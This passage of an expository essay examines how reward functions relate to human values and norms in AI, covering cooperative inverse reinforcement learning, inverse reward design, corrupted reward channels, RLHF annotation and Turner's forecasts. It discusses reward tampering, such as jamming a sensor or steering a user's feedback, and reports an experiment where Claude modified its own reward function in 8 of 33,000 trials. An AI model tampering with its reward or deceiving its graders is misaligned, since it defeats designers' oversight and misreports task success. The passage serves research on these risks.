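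They propose that reward is the evidence from which people learn about their values. This is meant to answer two questions. The first is where evidence about values comes from, if the facts about the outside world don't settle what a person should value. The second is what the brain's reward signal is for, if it isn't itself a person's values.

Their example is a first taste of escamoles. The taste is pleasant, so the eater concludes that escamoles are good. Then someone mentions that they are ant larvae, and the eater's disgust lowers this estimate. Someone else says that they are very healthy, which raises the estimate without any reward signal, because the eater already values health. The eater then reflects that people are automatically averse to putting insects in their mouths. The disgust would have occurred whether or not escamoles conflicted with the eater's values, so it is weak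 evidence about those values, and the eater partly reverses the earlier downgrade. Statisticians call this explaining away. If reward only strengthened habits, we wouldn't expect this reversal.

A critic quoted in *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* raises the case of a sadist who enjoys hurting people but doesn't endorse it and avoids doing it. The critic suggests that hurting people may still be one of the sadist's values, outweighed by others. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this isn't quite what they meant. On their model, the sadist could explain away the pleasure, as the eater did with the disgust, or could explain away the disapproval as something learned from other people and keep the pleasure as evidence. Which explanation is right depends on what the sadist already believes about where each feeling comes from.

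The argument also doesn't bridge Hume's gap between is and ought in the strict sense. Wentworth and Lorell describe values as a structure inside a person's mind, so a belief about them is a belief about how things are. The pleasant taste of escamoles is evidence that a person values them, but concluding that the person should eat them requires the further premise that people should pursue what they value.

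Both accounts also assume that there is something for the rewards to be evidence of, which is disputed. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Patrick Butlin notes that people seem to use several systems for learning values. If these use different reward functions, no single one is the person's own, and if reinforcement learning is a poor model of human choice, people may have no reward function at all. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that it is incomplete to identify our values with either the expected values or the rewards that a brain might represent. Neuroscientists disagree about whether brains explicitly represent the values of actions. Critics of that idea prefer policy-gradient models, but Fox and Loewenstein (2025) reply in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that these models also involve value.

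De Font-Reaulx answers that basic value is whatever quantity regulates a person's motivation, and that it needn't correspond to anything outside the mind. If a man called Kurt optimises for holiness, psychologists can explain everything he does even if nothing in the world is holy. This is a good reply to the charge that the theory requires objective values, but it weakens the comparison with perception, because a retinal signal can mislead only if the object is at some actual distance. The convergence condition likewise compares each signal with a true value, and it is unclear what that would be in Kurt's case. This problem doesn't arise for the rubbish robot, because what Alice wants can serve as the true value.

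### Learning from a person's actions

Engineers were using hidden goals of this kind before de Font-Reaulx, who cites two of their models. The first is from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). It is a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward at each step, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ is the person's action and aᴿ the robot's. Only the person observes the parameter θ. The robot's objective is always to maximise the person's reward, and only its beliefs about that reward change. So a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning learns to make coffee for them, without acquiring a goal of having coffee itself.

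Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as if nobody were learning from her, but in this game she has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so if she ignored the robot she would make two staples. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's. An observer who assumed she was only pursuing her immediate reward would wrongly conclude that she values staples and paperclips equally.

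Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen settings of θ. Robots that learned from demonstrations designed to teach lost less reward than robots that learned from an expert who simply did the task well. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to solve such games with much less computation and to relax the assumption that the person is rational.

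### Reading a reward function as a clue

Writing a reward function is also a human action, so a robot can treat the function as evidence of the person's goal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, call reward functions "merely observations" about what the designer wants. In their example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that must reach a target, preferably by crossing dirt instead of grass. The robot then meets lava, which she never considered. The environment she designed the function for had no lava, so a function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot should therefore treat the two functions as equally likely to be what she meant, even though she wrote only one.

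The formal step is a model of how designers choose. If w is the function the designer writes, w* the one she really wants and M the environment she has in mind, then

P(w | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × the average true reward of the behaviour that w produces in M)

Here w* represents the true reward, and β is the designer's skill at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this inference to one people make in conversation. Someone who hears that some apples are red infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

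A robot that maximised its average reward over these possibilities would ignore how much they differ, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made it choose the path with the highest worst-case reward. In their tests, the robot mostly avoided lava, even when the designer had given it no way to detect lava directly. It did worse when the designer's function rewarded labels, such as dirt, grass and target, that a classifier had assigned to each square. The robot then had to infer rewards for its raw sensor readings that would explain behaviour planned with those labels, and estimate how uncertain those rewards were. Its caution is also a defect, because it avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava.

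The same reasoning helps the rubbish robot decide whether to tip out its bin and refill it. Suppose it considers two hypotheses, that Alice wants a clean room and that she wants items binned for its own sake, and gives each a probability of 1/2. It then reads her reward function, which gives one point per piece dropped in a bin. It assumes that a designer who wants a clean room would write this function with probability 0.6, and that one who wants items binned would write it with probability 0.3. By Bayes' rule,

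P(clean room | function) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45 = 2/3

and the probability that she wants items binned is 1/3. Suppose emptying and refilling the bin is worth −10 if she wants a clean room and +5 if she wants items binned. On average it is worth

2/3 × (−10) + 1/3 × 5 = −5

so the robot leaves the bin alone. A robot that read the function literally would tip it out for the extra points.

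The evidential robot also has a reason to ask Alice before acting. If it leaves the bin alone, it gets 0. If it could ask first, there is a one-in-three chance that she would approve and it would gain 5, so her answer is worth up to about 1.67 on average. The literal robot would gain nothing by asking, because on its reading no answer could change what counts as success.

These results depend on the 0.6 and the 0.3, which somebody has to supply. One could argue that a designer who wants items binned is more likely to reward binning than one who wants a clean room. If we swap the numbers, the probability that Alice wants a clean room falls to 1/3, and refilling the bin is worth 0 on average. With 0.2 and 0.8 it is worth +2, and the robot tips out the bin. The robot can't estimate these probabilities from experience, because it never sees Alice's true goal next to the function she wrote. Everitt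 and colleagues point out in their 2019 work on reward tampering that the designer must specify how the evidence relates to the true reward, since the agent doesn't observe it. A designer who makes mistakes in her reward function may also make mistakes in that specification.

The list of hypotheses matters too. If Alice mainly wants a quiet office and that isn't on the list, the robot can become certain that she wants a clean room. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward, and that their simple model of designers' errors doesn't allow for systematic bias. As in the sugar example, the errors of a designer who always forgets the same thing don't cancel out.

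### When the reward signal is wrong

The other model de Font-Reaulx cites concerns the signal as delivered. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give every state s a true reward Ṙ(s) and a corruption function C_s, which turns it into the reward the agent observes:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Here C maps every true reward to 1 in the shower and leaves rewards unchanged elsewhere. They measure an agent's performance by its regret in true reward.

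Without assumptions about the corruption function C, no agent can do well. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, we can replace every true reward x with 1 − x and change C to match, and the agent will observe the same numbers. This construction resembles the one behind the anti-rational robot, and Everitt and colleagues use it to derive a similar bound, that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The house robot could bake cakes instead of standing in the shower, but the reward for cakes may be the corrupt one.

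Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can do badly even if it maximises expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. They make its task easy by assuming that it can reach any state and stay there, that high rewards are common and that only a few states are corrupt. After exploring, the agent still settles on the state whose observed reward is the best evidence of a high true reward, and in the worst case that state is corrupt. With ten states that might be corrupt, it can stay indefinitely in a state whose true reward is 0.1 while another state's is 1. An agent that maximises observed reward does equally badly. So treating reward as evidence doesn't protect an agent from corrupt rewards if it has no other evidence about the true reward.

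The agent learns about each state only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts a misleading reward in the shower. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that can learn about one state from another, for example by asking someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea. If at most q states are corrupt, such an agent can learn a state's true reward when it can assess that state from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With one corrupt state, three are enough, because at least two of them will give the true reward and the agent can follow the majority. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly advises people who train or select models to keep evidence of task quality that is independent of the score, and to decide in advance what to do when the two disagree.

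### Would such an agent tamper with its reward?

De Font-Reaulx claims that a rational agent of this kind wouldn't produce rewards for itself, because that would mean deliberately creating misleading evidence about its own goal. Suppose the rubbish robot can jam the lid sensor so that it always sends a 1. The 1 then arrives whether the room is clean or filthy, so it isn't evidence of either. A robot that aims for a clean room therefore gains nothing from the 1 and needn't be fooled by it, just as someone who knows how an optical illusion works needn't believe it.

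Everitt and colleagues support a careful version of this claim. In one example, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function favours rocks. The agent can change what it gets rewarded for by stepping on certain tiles, and visiting the user corrects the reward function. An agent that maximises observed reward makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding and collects everything. An agent that treats the correction as trustworthy evidence of what the user wants goes straight to the user and then collects diamonds.

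They prove that the evidential agent's only reason to influence the user's data is to make it more informative. The proof assumes that the data affects the world only through the agent's actions, carries no information about how the world works, and is not itself part of what the agent values. Even then, the agent may do harm, for example by forcibly interrogating the user to learn more.

The third assumption is the hardest to secure. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent that learns its goal from observations can never tell whether the goal is the reward signal or what the signal reports. Alice sends a reward to indicate that the room is clean, but the robot may conclude that she wants the reward to be sent. Both hypotheses predict a reward for every clean room, and both predict a 1 from a jammed sensor,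 so no observation can refute either. Suppose jamming the sensor is worth 10 if the goal is the signal and −2 if the goal is a clean room. The robot will then jam the sensor whenever it gives a probability above 1/6 to the hypothesis that the signal is the goal. A designer can exclude that hypothesis from the start, but the protection then comes from the prior rather than from treating reward as evidence.

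An agent can also end up with false rewards without trying to get them. Everitt and colleagues report that researchers disagreed about whether cooperative robots are vulnerable to this, and they constructed an example of one that is. The robot misperceives the person's actions in one of two states, so she always seems to prefer that state. The robot would observe the same thing if she preferred the other state and its perception were faulty, but it thinks faults are unlikely, so it stays in the first state forever. The case is contrived, and Everitt and colleagues say that cooperative robots may be less vulnerable than ordinary reinforcement learners.

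An agent that is still learning its goal can also steer what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker would bring a reward of 10 and being a doctor a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother is a way of choosing the answer. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable when the agent's beliefs about its reward function R come entirely from its beliefs about the environment μ, given its history h:

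P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The sum runs over the possible environments. It isn't enough for the agent's actions to leave the average outcome unchanged. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded for the other side's victory instead. Each reward function still has probability 1/2, but the program makes the switch because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

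De Font-Reaulx's agent avoids this as long as its actions can't change θ. A robot that aims to satisfy whatever Alice says at the end of the day is in the child's position, since it could gain by asking her when she is tired. Armstrong and colleagues propose that the agent instead pursue the reward function it would have learned under a fixed policy that it didn't choose. The robot would then gain nothing by influencing Alice's actual answer. But Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent may also ignore a genuine correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the fixed policy.

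## Whether a reward function can say what ought to be done

Suppose a robot learns exactly what Alice wants, and she wants it to throw away a colleague's notes. It can do this well or badly by her standard, but whether it should throw them away at all is a separate question. Designers use reward functions to judge behaviour, so a reward function supports an "ought" of some kind. People disagree about which kind and where its authority comes from.

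Knoks and Slavkovik approach the question through metanormative theory, which studies what moral, legal and prudential requirements have in common. Philosophers in this field sort normative words into classes, and Knoks and Slavkovik ask which classes apply to which parts of a reinforcement learning system.

### Right, good, fitting and a reason for

- Deontic words include "right", "wrong", "required" and "permissible". They don't come in degrees, so one action can't be slightly more permissible than another.
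- Evaluative words include "good", "bad" and "better". They do come in degrees, and something can be neither good nor bad.
- Fittingness words include "appropriate" and "justified", and they apply to a person's response to a situation. Someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly. Someone who donates because most doctors have brown eyes does not, although the donation is the same.
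- Reason-based words include "a reason for" and "a reason against". A reason counts towards a verdict without settling it. If a man can save a drowning child only by missing dinner with a friend, he should save the child. His promise to the friend is still a reason to go to dinner, which helps to explain why he feels he should apologise.

Textbooks often describe the agent as maximising its own reward, so Knoks and Slavkovik begin by treating the reward function as the agent's self-interest. A step, meaning an action in a state, is good for the agent if its reward is positive, bad if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. They call this a local judgment. A step that belongs to the optimal policy is globally good, and it is also right and fitting. If the rubbish robot loses 0.1 points for every step it drives, driving to the kitchen is locally bad but still right if the kitchen is full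 of cans. To bring in morality, Knoks and Slavkovik add a second reward function and apply the same words to it in the same way.

| Verdicts of Knoks and Slavkovik | Deontic | Evaluative | Fittingness | Reason-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A step, judged locally | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A step, judged globally | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reward signal | No | Yes | No | Yes |

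Two entries in the first row conflict with the argument behind the table. Knoks and Slavkovik explain why a step is right or fitting only through the optimal policy, and a step's own reward doesn't show whether it belongs to that policy. For example, the drive to the kitchen is right even though its reward is negative.

The other entries for fittingness are doubtful too. In the donation example, a response is fitting only if it is to the right thing. A robot that picks up cans because they are red can follow the optimal policy as long as every can is red, but it resembles the donor who was thinking about brown eyes. A reward function can therefore identify the right action without showing whether the agent took it for a good reason.

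### What the sign of a reward means

Subtracting a constant from every reward can change the rewards' signs without changing which policy is best. Suppose the rubbish robot works a shift of 100 steps, with a reward of 1 for each piece it bins and 0 for every other step. If we then subtract 2 from every reward, binning a piece earns −1 and everything else earns −2. Without discounting, the return of every policy falls by 200, so the best policy stays the same. On Knoks and Slavkovik's reading, in which positive rewards mean "good" and negative ones "bad", binning rubbish has gone from good to bad, although what the robot should do hasn't changed.

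In general, adding a constant c to every reward in a task of T steps adds the same amount to the return of every policy:

c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹)

If the task never ends and the discount factor γ is below 1, adding a constant c to every reward shifts the value of every state by c/(1 − γ). Engineers sometimes subtract the average reward from every reward because this can speed up learning, without changing their view of what is good.

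The sign does matter when the agent's behaviour affects how long the task lasts, as with the maze robot that would stay inside if each step earned +1. Suppose the rubbish robot can switch itself off at any time and earn nothing from then on. Under the original rewards it has no reason to do so. After the subtraction, it loses 1 or 2 points with every further step, so it switches off at once. In tasks like this, the sign of the reward determines whether a step is better or worse than having stopped, which is still a comparison and depends on giving the time after the end a value of zero.

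A designer can decide that zero stands for "neutral", but in the fixed shift this is only a convention and does not affect which policy is best. Potential shaping causes a similar problem for the sizes of rewards, since it can move the whole reward from binning a can to picking one up. Moving the zero point and potential shaping both leave the ranking of policies unchanged, so "better" has a firmer basis in the mathematics than "good".

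A reward function also provides a basis for calling a policy "right", but the standard is demanding. If only optimal policies are right, a robot that bins 99 pieces when it could have binned 100 has acted wrongly. People usually accept that an act can be permissible without being the best available. A designer could count every policy above a certain return as permissible, but she would have to choose that threshold herself because the reward function doesn't contain it.

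### Good in only one respect

Knoks and Slavkovik also find it strange that, with a single reward function, actions can be good in only one respect. They compare smoking a cigarette, which is pleasant but unhealthy, with going for a run, which is uncomfortable but healthy. Rewards of 2 for smoking and 3 for running would show which is better overall, but not that each has something in its favour that the other lacks. Likewise, a function that gives 100 for saving the child and 1 for going to dinner ranks the two acts correctly, but the score of 100 doesn't show that the man broke a promise.

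Designers can write a reward function as a sum of parts. In one version of the video game Pac-Man that Knoks and Slavkovik discuss, eating a dot earns 10 points and colliding with a dangerous ghost loses 500. Anyone reading the function can see both considerations, but an ordinary learning algorithm receives only the total.

Vector rewards keep the parts separate. Knoks and Slavkovik look more favourably on a system by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that gives each ethical value its own reward function and ranks the values in a strict order, but they object that the order never changes. A promise may matter more than someone's welfare in one situation and less in another. A reward function that depends on the state could change the weights from case to case, but the designer would then need to know the right weights for every case, which is most of what a moral theory is supposed to provide.

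### Cake or Death

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, put an agent's moral uncertainty into this kind of system. In one of their examples, Armstrong's Cake or Death, an agent thinks baking cakes for people and killing people are equally likely to be ethical. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion who knows the answer. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, killing earns 3 if killing is ethical, and everything else earns 0.

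| Policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Bake at once | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is ethical | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 |

The best policy is to ask the companion, and Abel and colleagues call this sensible. Knoks and Slavkovik object that this policy includes killing three people if the companion says so, because the reward function makes that the morally best act. They describe a parallel case in which an agent is unsure whether it is rational to eat nutritious food or to commit suicide, asks, and does whatever it is told.

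They also complain that the policy is moral only incidentally, because the agent chose it to maximise expected reward. This complaint is less persuasive, because the reward in the example is the moral reward, and acting on one's best estimate of what is moral seems reasonable when one doesn't know.

Another problem is that asking carries no penalty. If the penalty were more than 0.5, the best policy would be to kill three people without asking, because 2 minus the penalty would be less than 1.5. An agent that couldn't ask would also kill them, but only because the designers put the two moral views on one scale and gave killing the larger number. If three ethical killings had a reward of 0.3 instead of 3, that agent would bake, since 0.5 is more than 0.15. *Reinforcement learning under moral uncertainty* explains that designers can weight each theory's reward function by their degree of belief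 in the theory and add the results only if the theories share a scale, and that it is often unclear how to create one.

In Cake or Death, the agent does everything its reward function requires, so anyone who objects to the killing has to appeal to a standard outside the function. This holds even if the case is partly a joke, as Knoks and Slavkovik allow it may be.

### The premises a reward function lacks

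Even within the example, the numbers determine what the agent should do only when combined with an instruction to maximise or minimise them. Knoks and Slavkovik note that the reward function provides a standard "together with the implicit call to maximize". Control engineers often work with costs, which they minimise. An engineer who took the rubbish robot's points for costs would conclude from the same numbers that the robot should stay away from the bin.

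Adding the instruction "maximise" to a reward function produces only an instrumental ought, which applies to an agent that already has the goal of earning reward. Offering more reward can't show that anyone should adopt that goal. A designer could write a second function that rewards adopting the first, but someone could then ask why the second one matters.

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that maximisation implies a moral theory, hedonistic act utilitarianism, on which an act is right if it produces the most pleasure. The utilitarian and the reinforcement learning agent both choose an act by estimating the future total of a signal that isn't itself moral, which is pleasure for the utilitarian and reward for the agent. She concludes that familiar objections to utilitarianism reappear as AI safety problems, including reward hacking.

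Reward maximisation resembles utilitarianism in adding up value, so enough cans can outweigh any finite penalty. Critics of utilitarianism have long objected to such trade-offs. But utilitarians also hold that everyone's happiness counts, and a function that counts only cans does not measure happiness. A reward function can also penalise an act such as lying regardless of its consequences, which an act utilitarian would not do. Roff says that the design of the reward function determines which values the agent's behaviour will realise or undermine. An agent can therefore maximise reward in pursuit of many different goals.

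### How a record of judgments becomes a target

Developers usually justify a reward by appealing to what people prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models, makes this appeal explicit. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* explains that the method emerged for tasks where it is hard to design a reward function directly. His example is two poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots. There is no correct answer about which is better, so developers ask people to choose, then train a reward model to predict their choices.

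The Bradley–Terry model, a common way to do this, gives each answer a score r. It is the formula for noisily rational choice with two options and β at 1:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose 75% of people prefer poem A to poem B. The odds are 3 to 1, so exp(r_A − r_B) = 3 and the difference between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the scores start out equal, the model predicts that 50% will prefer A, and fitting widens the gap towards 1.1, the value that makes the observed choices most probable.

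The model's prediction depends only on the gap between two scores. Scores of 1.1 and 0 make the same prediction as −5 and −6.1, so a positive score doesn't mean that a poem is good, just as a positive reward didn't mean that a step was good. One of two dangerous answers to a medical question can still score above the other. The gap also doesn't show whether three-quarters of people firmly prefer A or everyone wavers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that fitting one reward model to many people's choices is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that uses how each voter ranks the options but ignores how strongly they feel.

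At this stage the reward model is a description, and evidence can refute it. If 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the two reward gaps are ln 3 each and add up to ln 9. The model therefore predicts odds of 9 to 1, meaning that 90% of people prefer A to C. If only 60% do, the model is wrong and the researchers should change it.

Once the developers stop changing the reward model and start training the language model to score highly on it, a low score counts against the answer. The reward model's contents are the same, but it now serves as a target rather than a record of what people prefer. If it underrates a poem that people would love, training makes the language model less likely to write that poem.

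Someone who compares two poems and says that A is better than B hasn't said that anyone should write more poems like A, or that a machine should write poems at all. Lambert reports a similar complaint from development economics, that theories of revealed preference may only lead back to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

### Which question the judges answered

People's judgments also depend on whether they are asked about a fact or a rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four codes of conduct: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. They collected 2,000 images or short texts for each code, and 20 people labelled each item under each of two conditions.

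In the descriptive condition, people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a person found any of them. In the normative condition, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

Logically, the two procedures should give the same results, but people found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. The two procedures produced significantly different labels for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

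A gap remained even when the researchers told the descriptive group more about the situation, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, so it doesn't seem to arise only because the people who saw the rule knew more. It also didn't matter whether people gave their verdict before or after naming the features. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people are lenient when judging close cases because a wrong verdict can harm someone, while a wrong description is only a mistake.

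The same gap appeared in classifiers trained on the labels. Those trained on the descriptive labels were less accurate at predicting people's verdicts than those trained on the normative ones, and they flagged violations where people had found none. The loss of accuracy was comparable to the loss from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data. The study didn't involve reinforcement learning, but a reward model trained on descriptive labels would probably be too harsh for the same reason.

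These results show that developers can't reliably turn facts into verdicts by adding "if the feature is present, it breaks the rule", even when the rule is written exactly that way. They don't show that the verdicts have authority, because the participants judged only whether a skirt broke the dress code, not whether the code was fair.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) use "descriptive" and "prescriptive" for a different contrast. Descriptive annotation collects people's own opinions, while prescriptive annotation requires everyone to apply one standard from written guidelines. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. In the results, κ measures agreement, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

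| What the group received | Average agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group shows that the detailed guidelines produced the agreement, since a question about criteria had no such effect without them.

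The two kinds of annotation also differ in what disagreement means, which is again a difference in direction of fit. When two people give their own opinions, their disagreement may be part of what the researchers wanted to record, but when they are applying guidelines, it means that one of them has made a mistake or the guidelines need more work.

Balagopalan and colleagues count both methods as descriptive, because people classify a post without deciding whether it breaks a platform's rules. The two studies therefore separate two questions a developer has to answer: whose standard the judges should use, and whether they should report a feature or give a verdict.

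High agreement among annotators does not prove that their standard is good, because twenty people can apply a bad definition consistently. Röttger and colleagues point out that somebody has to choose which belief to encode and may ignore minorities, though written guidelines at least let others see and challenge the choice. Even with written guidelines, annotators rarely record which one led them to a label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that they should. Otherwise a reward model learns from the labels without the reasons for them, just as reasons are lost when a reward function adds up its parts.

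### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems that work in many contexts. A preference is only a ranking, and people usually have reasons for it. Two people may prefer the same film to another, the first for its beauty and the second for its humor, and their rankings alone give little guidance about which film each will like next. Utility theory requires preferences to be consistent and shows how to satisfy them, but doesn't explain which ones are acceptable.

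Preferences also change. If Alice changes her mind because she has learned something, a system could aim at what she would want if she were better informed. But people's preferences also change when they adapt to oppressive conditions or become addicted, and the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. A system that serves Alice's current preferences may also manipulate them. To rule that out, its designers would have to decide which changes are legitimate, and her preferences can't settle this because they are what is changing.

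Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to judge an AI system by the norms of its role. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user values, leaves hard choices to her, and might refuse to help her harm someone. They think developers already follow this approach but call it alignment with preferences. When annotators compare two answers, they judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, and seldom which they would personally enjoy. On this account, their judgments are evidence about a norm but don't give the norm its authority.

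However, the norms of a role are conditional too. A good getaway driver is fast and discreet, but that gives nobody a reason to become one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that somebody has to decide what each role requires, and they want everyone with a stake to negotiate it. The norms then get their authority from the agreement. But negotiators have to say what they would accept, so the agreement still depends on their preferences about norms.

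### Which human values to learn

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Patrick Butlin points out that "what people value" could mean what they choose, what they desire or believe to be good, the values their brains assign to actions and outcomes, or whatever they are innately disposed to find rewarding. He proposes that each of these is a good target for an AI system only if a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it.

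A life full of innate reward would have much of what makes a life good, including food, company and little pain. If progress in learning is also rewarding, as some psychologists think, such a life would also include knowledge and perhaps achievement. But direct stimulation of the brain might produce just as much reward, and so might a machine that simulated a happy life. Many philosophers think that a life inside such a machine wouldn't be good.

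In his test, Butlin judges the reward function against a view about what makes a life good. If the reward function determined what is good, its score for the simulated life could not be wrong, and there would be nothing to test.

### What can be said for preferences

Some defenders of preferences argue from rationality. Suppose Alice prefers a clean kitchen to a clean hallway, the hallway to the office, and the office to the kitchen, and will pay £1 to swap any of these for one she prefers. Someone can sell her three swaps in turn and leave her where she started, £3 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump, and it is a good argument against circular preferences.

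Money pumps give weaker support to the axiom that any two options must be comparable, which is also a condition for expressing a goal as a Markov reward. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, an agent that can't compare some options can avoid exploitation by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. An argument from consistency also can't establish that a preference is worth satisfying, because people can consistently want terrible things.

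The economist John Harsanyi offered an argument about groups. Suppose that everyone's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that everyone has the same beliefs, and that an AI system's preferences satisfy the axioms too. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one outcome to another, so does the system. Harsanyi proved that the system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

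U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Harsanyi's theorem gives preferences a central place, but it doesn't determine how much weight each person's preferences should get. He argued for equal weights from the moral premise that a fair judge should imagine being equally likely to be anyone.

The choice of which preferences to sum also matters. If most users of a language model say they would enjoy copyrighted stories from it, that is good evidence that they would enjoy them, but not that the developers should provide them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, however many users want the stories.

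The case for treating a reward function as a prescription is most convincing in narrow contexts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that when people buy groceries or plan a trip, for example, they are often willing to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort, and a single score can represent the result. In many of these cases, the person whose preferences are represented is also entitled to make the decision. If Alice wants her robot to clean the kitchen before the hallway, an outsider who disagrees needs a reason to overrule her. If she has overlooked something, such as a visitor about to arrive through the hallway, the robot can tell her and let her decide.

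Alice's preference has authority here because she is entitled to decide how to clean her office, and the reward function has authority only as a statement of her decision. The colleague's notes are different, because the colleague has a say in what happens to them. A larger reward for throwing the notes away would show that Alice wants them gone more, but it wouldn't give her more right to decide.

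## Whether trained models come to pursue reward

A robot trained on Alice's reward function might come to care about the points themselves and bin cans only because doing so earns points. Her function would then describe both the robot's aim and her standard for its behaviour. Whether ordinary training produces such systems is an empirical question, and the evidence changed a good deal between 2022 and 2026.

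### Turner's forecast and its revision

In 2022 Turner predicted that deep reinforcement learning would not produce agents that value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. This prediction could be wrong even if his conceptual claims about reward are right. He argued that early rewards cannot strengthen thoughts about reward, because an untrained network has none, and that by the time the network could have them, it would already care about other things. He thought people develop in the same way, since they come to value their friends and interests long before they hear about the brain's reward system.

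Turner later gave up this argument for language models. A language model is first trained to predict text (pretraining), and some of that text is about rewards, graders and machines that pursue reward. The model can therefore already produce thoughts such as "the grader will probably check this" when reinforcement learning begins, and if such a thought leads to a high score, the update strengthens it. By 2025 Turner had two more reasons to consider reward optimisers more likely than before. Models may have learned the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward, and may behave accordingly. Developers could also probably make a reward optimiser on purpose, perhaps just by telling a model to be one.

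He still expected that ordinary training would not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser, but said a published result could prove him wrong. It would have to show a trained system meeting his test for a reward optimiser, which was choosing reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Systems that developers had instructed to maximise reward, or trained on examples of doing so, wouldn't count.

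A second prediction is that any such system would be imitating stories about misbehaving AI. This prediction fails only if such a system appears and there is good evidence that it was not imitating those stories. Researchers could provide that evidence by getting the same result from a model whose pretraining text never mentioned AI.

Turner's main evidence was a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers led the language model Claude step by step towards tampering with its own reward function. The function was plainly broken, yet Claude modified it in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This supports the causal view, because Claude could have raised its reward by tampering and almost never did. But the experiment used a model that is now old and tested only tampering. A model can also pursue reward by predicting what the grader will like and doing that, and Turner agrees that tampering experiments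 don't cover this.

### Models that reason about their graders

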